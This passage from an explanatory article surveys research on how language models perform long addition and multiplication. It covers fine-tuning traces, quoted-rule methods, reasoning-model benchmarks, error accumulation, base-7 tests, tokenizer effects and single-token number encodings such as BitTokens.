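| | Goat | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7 billion | 3 billion |
| Number tokens | single digits | up to three digits, left-to-right |
| Training examples | about 1 million, four operations | 1,800 traces and 8,100 sub-skill examples |
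| Long number × one digit | learned without a trace | 42.1% with a trace |
| Two long numbers | learned with a trace | not tested |
| Longer than in training | poor | not tested |

However, Goat was trained on about a hundred times as many examples and is more than twice as large. Its traces are also far shorter, with about one line for each digit of the smaller number, while Llama 3.2 has to write a paragraph for each digit of the larger one. Any of these differences could explain the gap, even if tokenisation had no effect. A more informative experiment would train Llama 3.2 on a million of Goat's examples, or LLaMA-7B on the 1,800 wordy traces.

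### Quoting the rule at every step

Other researchers have fine-tuned pretrained models on traces that also spell out the rule behind each step, and tested them on longer numbers. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, began with evidence that ordinary traces teach a model individual steps but not the rule it would need to work out a missing one. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on traces for adding two-digit numbers, leaving out every sum in which both numbers were between 40 and 60. The model could then add 42 and 43 but not 47 and 48. The second sum needs the step 4 + 4 + 1, which never occurred in the training data, whereas 4 + 4 without a carry had occurred in the units column of other sums.

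In their method, rule-following fine-tuning, the model works through a Python program in the prompt, as in the traces that Yang and colleagues later used with Llama 3.1. The operands are lists of digits. For the tens column of [7,8,5,3] + [8,6,8,8,1,0], the model should:

1. quote the line that removes the last digit of a list;
2. write the second list before and after, as [8,6,8,8,1] and [8,6,8,8], and record the digit 1;
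3. quote the line that adds the two digits and the carry;
4. fill in the numbers, 5 + 1 + 0 = 6.

Hu and colleagues trained on numbers of one to five digits and tested on longer ones:

| Model | Training examples | Longer numbers, with quoted rules | Longer numbers, with an ordinary trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 150,000 or 500,000 (the paper gives both) | 91.1% at 9 digits | under 40% at 9 digits |
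| GPT-3.5 | 100 | over 95% at 12 digits | over 40 points lower at 12 digits |

Llama 2 still splits numbers into single-digit tokens, so it saw the digits in the same form in both kinds of trace, apart from the commas. Its results are therefore good evidence that the fuller trace helps for reasons unrelated to the tokenizer. The fuller trace also uses more tokens, and Hu and colleagues allowed 4,096 for it, compared with 512 for the ordinary trace.

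The comparison is harder to interpret for GPT-3.5, because its tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left. The lists give every digit its own token, but in the ordinary trace the model has to recopy undivided numbers such as 687042. This may help to explain why, with 100 examples, GPT-3.5 did worse with the ordinary trace than with no trace. Hu and colleagues think the trace conflicted with the way the model already added. With 5,000 examples, the ordinary trace did better than direct answers trained on 100 examples, but still did worse than the quoted rules.

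Separate digits can't be the whole explanation, though. Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a bare record of the program's variables after each line. This record used the same lists of digits, but the model generalised to longer numbers much less well. The quoted-rule trace adds a heading for each stage and a worked-out version of each line.

In the ablations, removing the quoted lines reduced accuracy most, and removing the headings also clearly reduced it. Removing the program from the prompt made little difference and sometimes helped. So a model that has learned the procedure doesn't need to see the rules beforehand, but does better if it writes down the relevant rule just before applying it.

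Most of the remaining mistakes were in handling lists. In the example above, Llama 2 removed the 1 correctly but recorded the removed digit as 8, which was now at the end of the list, and got 5 + 8 = 13. In other cases it removed two digits at once. Llama 2 made such copying mistakes far less often than Lee and colleagues' small model, at least until the numbers got much longer.

Stronger pretrained models needed fewer examples. Llama 2 with 70 billion weights did about as well with 20,000 examples as the smaller version with 150,000. The weaker davinci-002, given the same 100 examples as GPT-3.5, generalised only to about eight digits. Hu and colleagues suspect that following written rules is a general skill that a model can apply to a new task.

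### Practising on other rules first

Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on the 7-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen 2.5 in *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers*. Because Qwen gives each digit its own token, they could drop the lists, so their addition program works directly on the written number and removes its last character at each step.

They first trained the models to execute 76 other programs on inputs of up to 15 items. Most of the programs came from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. They then fine-tuned the models on a new task with 5,000 examples of length 1 to 5, and tested them on lengths up to 30. Addition was one of twelve such tasks. In the revised version of the study, *Beyond Single-Task* (2025), the larger model added 30-digit numbers with 95% accuracy after training on sums of up to five digits.

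That is six times the length of the longest sums in training, but only twice the length of the longest inputs, since the other programs had inputs of up to 15 items. The model had never added 15-digit numbers, but it had practised running a loop 15 times. The errors suggest that this practice was important. Models without it often left a loop too early or kept going until they ran out of space, while models with it came much closer to the correct number of repetitions.

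Hu, Kang and colleagues also checked whether the practised models did better only because they fitted the new examples more closely. They stopped fine-tuning the practised models early, when these fitted the training data less well than the fully fine-tuned unpractised models. The practised models were still more accurate on longer inputs. In another test, the team replaced the Python program for summing a number's digits with numbered instructions in English. The practised model kept its advantage at lengths of 12 and above, so it had learned more than a few Python commands.

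Hu, Kang and colleagues excluded long multiplication from the collection of tasks because they wanted each step to be easy for the model, and they considered multiplying large integers too hard. Goat's trace shows one way to split such a multiplication into steps that a model can learn, but none of these studies combined it with quoted rules or with practice on other programs.

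## Long arithmetic in current reasoning models

In the training experiments so far, a researcher designed each trace. Reasoning models write their own working before they answer, often thousands of tokens long, and no experimenter sets the format. Researchers have tested how well these models do long arithmetic when told not to use a calculator or run code. The most detailed measurements cover 2025 models that newer versions have replaced, so the results don't show what the best models can do now.

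### The same model with and without reasoning

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight models from 2025 on 500 problems per task. An answer counted as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right. They ran most of the models twice, once with as much reasoning as possible and once with little or none. These are the results for multiplication:

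| Model | Little or no reasoning | Maximum reasoning | Tokens per problem, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| gpt-oss-120b | not tested | 87.2% | 1,820 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% | 5,789 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 27.8% | 13,698 |

The gap was much smaller for addition and subtraction, where GPT-5 scored 76.6% with minimal reasoning and 98.4% with maximum reasoning. It was even larger for division (6.6% and 91.4%) than for multiplication.

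The low scores come from a mixture of easy and hard problems. The two numbers multiplied had between 2 and 34 significant digits in total, spread evenly over that range. A model that succeeded only when the total was six or less would score about 15%, close to GPT-5's score with minimal reasoning. This fits a remark in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026) that most models, without reasoning, can multiply three-digit numbers correctly over 90% of the time, while five-digit numbers are still too hard for the leading models.

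When GPT-5 got a product wrong with minimal reasoning, its answer was usually the right size and the first few digits were correct. Kreitner and colleagues also counted the digits before the first error, and their averages imply about three for the wrong answers.

Kreitner and colleagues report that reasoning through a single calculation takes 5,000 to 30,000 tokens. The upper end comes from raising numbers to powers, for which GPT-5 generated about 28,000 tokens per problem. But gpt-oss-120b needed far fewer than 5,000 tokens for multiplication and was still more accurate than every other model except GPT-5. The two Gemini models generated the most tokens and scored the lowest.

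A single run through long multiplication can't account for this much text. In the format of Cho and colleagues, the trace for two 17-digit numbers would contain 884 digits, about a tenth of GPT-5's average. The rest is probably explanation, checking and repeated attempts, but OpenAI doesn't show the full reasoning. Kreitner and colleagues can't rule out that the closed models made hidden tool calls, so they treat those models' scores as upper bounds.

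### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$:

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 1,000 steps without a mistake in about 37% of attempts. Reasoning models can do better if they notice and fix their errors, or worse if one error makes others more likely.

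Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, measured how accuracy falls as numbers get longer. (They are not the Hou and colleagues who designed the trace based on Turing machines.) They asked four models to add two numbers of equal length with all tools switched off, usually testing 100 sums at each length. Accuracy stayed high for shorter numbers, then fell to 50% at these lengths:

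| Model | Digits at which half the sums are right |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 344 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 |
| Grok 4 | 73 |

Each prompt contained ten sums, so a reply for 300-digit numbers needed about 3,000 answer digits. The models might have handled longer numbers if each prompt had contained only one sum.

The drop was steeper than $p^n$ predicts. If the error rate per digit were constant, a model that gets half of its 344-digit sums right would get 71% right at half that length and 25% at double. Hou, Zhou and colleagues fitted this formula instead:

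$$\text{accuracy} = e^{-\beta_0 N \alpha^{N-1}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of digits, $\beta_0$ is the error rate per digit for very short numbers, and $\alpha$ is the factor by which this rate grows with each added digit. With $\alpha = 1$, the rate is constant. The fitted values of $\alpha$ ranged from 1.003 to 1.10 across 19 model-task combinations. They imply an accuracy of 73% to 89% at half the length where accuracy is 50%, and at most 18% at double that length. Other formulas with a similarly steep drop fitted about as well, but a constant error rate fitted clearly worse in all 19 cases.

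This pattern also appeared in a task without carries. The models had to replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, so no step depended on any other. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far worse on this task than on addition, falling to 50% at 21 letters with a 13-letter alphabet. One possible reason is that the model gives each digit its own token but may split a random string of letters irregularly. Hou, Zhou and colleagues didn't test this.

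They conclude that errors at different steps are not independent. The data also fit a simpler explanation, that each step gets harder as the number gets longer, for example because the model has to find the right digit among more of them. The error rate would then rise with length even if no mistake caused another.

Bie and colleagues looked at one kind of mistake in sums with the same number of opportunities for it, and found evidence that the errors were independent. They call a carry "close" if the column adds up to 9, just too little to carry, or to 10, just enough. About a fifth of columns in random sums have close carries. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were at close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often added misaligned digits.

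They then selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many of these carries each model got right before its first carry error. For several models, the counts roughly followed the pattern expected if every close carry had the same chance of going wrong. Gemma 3 27B fitted this pattern best, while several others made fewer mistakes at the last close carry.

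This is compatible with the steeper drop. Bie and colleagues compared steps within sums of similar length and left out sums with misaligned digits, whereas Hou, Zhou and colleagues compared different lengths and counted every kind of error. Carry errors could be independent while misalignment becomes more common in longer numbers.

If shorter calculations have a lower error rate per step, splitting a long one into parts should help. Hou, Zhou and colleagues tested this on a task from quantum physics, in which the model multiplies two strings of symbols position by position and keeps track of an overall factor. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 50% point rose from about 80 symbols to 136 when it worked on two halves separately, and to 155 with three parts. Gemini 2.5 Flash often split the problem wrongly or made mistakes when joining the results. The researchers didn't test splitting on addition, where the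 model would also have to pass carries between the parts.

### Repeated attempts in base 10 and base 7

Another way to deal with errors is to retry the whole problem. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem. The models were four small versions of DeepSeek-R1, two of Qwen3 and the two gpt-oss models. They tested each model on 50 additions and 50 multiplications at every length from one to ten digits, in base 10 and in base 7.

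Base 7 uses only the digits 0 to 6, and a column carries when it reaches 7. The procedure for long addition is otherwise unchanged, but the familiar results no longer apply. For 365 + 254, the columns are:

| Column | Base 10 | Base 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 + 4 = 9, write 9 | 5 + 4 = nine, write 2 and carry 1 |
| Next column | 6 + 5 = 11, write 1 and carry 1 | 6 + 5 + 1 = twelve, write 5 and carry 1 |
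| Front column | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 |
| Answer | 619 | 652 |

A model may have seen 5 + 4 = 9 many thousands of times in training, and perhaps even 365 + 254 = 619. In base 7, recalling these results gives the wrong answer, so the model has to carry out the procedure with the new rule given in the prompt. The test therefore helps to separate models that can follow the procedure from those that rely on memorised results.

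The separation isn't perfect, because a model can convert the numbers to base 10, calculate there and convert back, which takes extra steps. A model can also have learned the procedure but make more mistakes because its training included little base 7 arithmetic. The size of the numbers doesn't explain the difficulty, since a ten-digit number in base 7 has at most nine digits in base 10.

Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once in 32 attempts, at all ten lengths. In base-7 multiplication, an average of 40% of the problems remained unsolved. Some of the results for base 7 show how much the benefit of retrying varies:

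| Model | Problem in base 7 | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | adding 3-digit numbers | 8% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | multiplying 6-digit numbers | 14% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | multiplying 4-digit numbers | 0% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | multiplying numbers of 7 or more digits | 0% | 0% |

One extra digit can make a problem much harder for a model. DeepSeek-R1 7B solved 94% of three-digit base-7 multiplications within 32 attempts, but only 26% of four-digit ones. Longer problems aren't always harder, though. At low digit counts, gpt-oss-120b's results on base-7 multiplication went up and down as the numbers got longer.

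The figures for six-digit multiplication also show that some problems are harder for the model than others. If every attempt at every problem had a 14% chance of success, 32 attempts at each would solve about 99% of the problems. The model solved 84%, so its chance on some of them must have been much lower than 14%.

A problem counts as solved in these scores if any of the 32 answers is correct. A user who didn't know the correct answer would still have to work out which of the 32 to trust, so the scores measure whether a model can sometimes solve a problem rather than how reliably it does.

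Liu and colleagues cut off each attempt at 10,240 tokens, which may explain some of the failures. Attempts at base-7 multiplication averaged 7,391 tokens, compared with 2,702 for base-10 addition, so the limit may have stopped many of the longer multiplication attempts before they gave an answer.

### What number tokens can explain

Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 did better at lengths divisible by three, which is the clearest sign of the tokenizer's effect on these models' arithmetic. The rate at which GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned digits also rose and fell in a three-digit cycle, and Anthropic's token counts for Claude Opus 4.1 increase by one for every three digits. The models with single-digit tokens showed no such pattern.

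The tokenizer doesn't explain the large differences in overall accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash both use single-digit tokens, yet Pro reached 344 digits before half of its sums were wrong, and Flash only 79. In multiplication, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b were the most accurate with tokens of up to three digits. DeepSeek V3.1 also uses these longer tokens, and it scored almost the same as Qwen3, which uses single digits. (Kreitner and colleagues list Qwen3 among the models with longer number tokens, but Altıntaş and colleagues found that it splits numbers into single digits.)

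The tokenizer also cannot explain why GPT-5's multiplication score rose from 14.2% to 97.8%, because the tokens were the same in both tests. Longer tokens may still make the reasoning less efficient. A reasoning model can write the digits separately before it calculates, as GPT-3.5 did when it restated a sum with commas, but this uses more tokens and creates another chance to miscopy a digit.

### A whole number in one token

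Kreitner and colleagues propose to avoid the written steps altogether. Their method, BitTokens, represents every number as a single token whose vector contains the number's binary digits. It uses the standard 64-bit format in which computers store decimals:

$$v = (-1)^s \times (1 + f) \times 2^{E - 1023}$$

One bit gives the sign $s$, 11 bits give the exponent $E$, and 52 bits give the fraction $f$. For example, 6 is $1.5 \times 2^2$ and 12 is $1.5 \times 2^3$, so they have the same fraction and different exponents. The vector also contains the bits of the number's reciprocal (1/6 for 6), which makes division easier to learn. To write a number, the network predicts all 64 bits in one forward pass, and training corrects each bit separately.

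FoNE, which represents a number by points on circles, also writes a number in one pass. The circles suit addition, because adding two numbers adds their angles. Multiplication has no such shortcut, so the network would have to recover the digits, multiply them, handle the carries and convert the result back into angles. BitTokens gives the network the binary digits directly, and the product of two bits is 1 only if both are 1.

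Kreitner and colleagues trained the same network of 117 million weights from scratch with different number tokens. It learned ordinary text, number comparison and arithmetic together, and answered without a trace. These are the exact-match accuracies:

| Number tokens | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication | Division | Tokens in a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three digits | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% | 10.3 |
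| Single digits | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% | 17.7 |
| FoNE | 76.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% | 2.4 |
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 2.0 |

On the same kind of multiplication problem, the small network with BitTokens was as accurate as GPT-5 with maximum reasoning, but used two tokens where GPT-5 used thousands. The small network had trained on up to 30 million such problems, whereas GPT-5 is a general model.

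The result for ordinary tokens is good evidence that single digits make direct multiplication easier to learn. Single-digit tokens also gave higher accuracy when each network trained only on multiplication, with the same total number of tokens. That total can hold about 1.6 times as many problems with three-digit tokens, so the three-digit network's lower accuracy isn't due to training on fewer problems. However, the single-digit network gets more forward passes per answer, which may be part of its advantage.

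Kreitner and colleagues trained their network with BitTokens on easy problems first and moved on to harder ones as it improved. Without this schedule, BitTokens did worse at multiplication than single-digit tokens. Using decimal digits instead of bits in the vector also greatly reduced accuracy.

Answering in one pass is less accurate when a calculation has several stages. When calculating the mean of a list of numbers, networks with single-digit or three-digit tokens got nearly all the leading digits right, while the network with BitTokens got only about half. Kreitner and colleagues suggest that ordinary tokens let the network refine the answer digit by digit, using the digits it has already written as a scratchpad.

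The format's fixed size also limits it to 15 to 17 significant digits, so it can't store the exact product of two ten-digit numbers, let alone a 344-digit sum. For longer numbers, a model would have to split the calculation into pieces that fit and write down the intermediate results. Kreitner and colleagues suggest combining BitTokens with written reasoning in this way, but they haven't tested it, and all their BitTokens experiments used small models.
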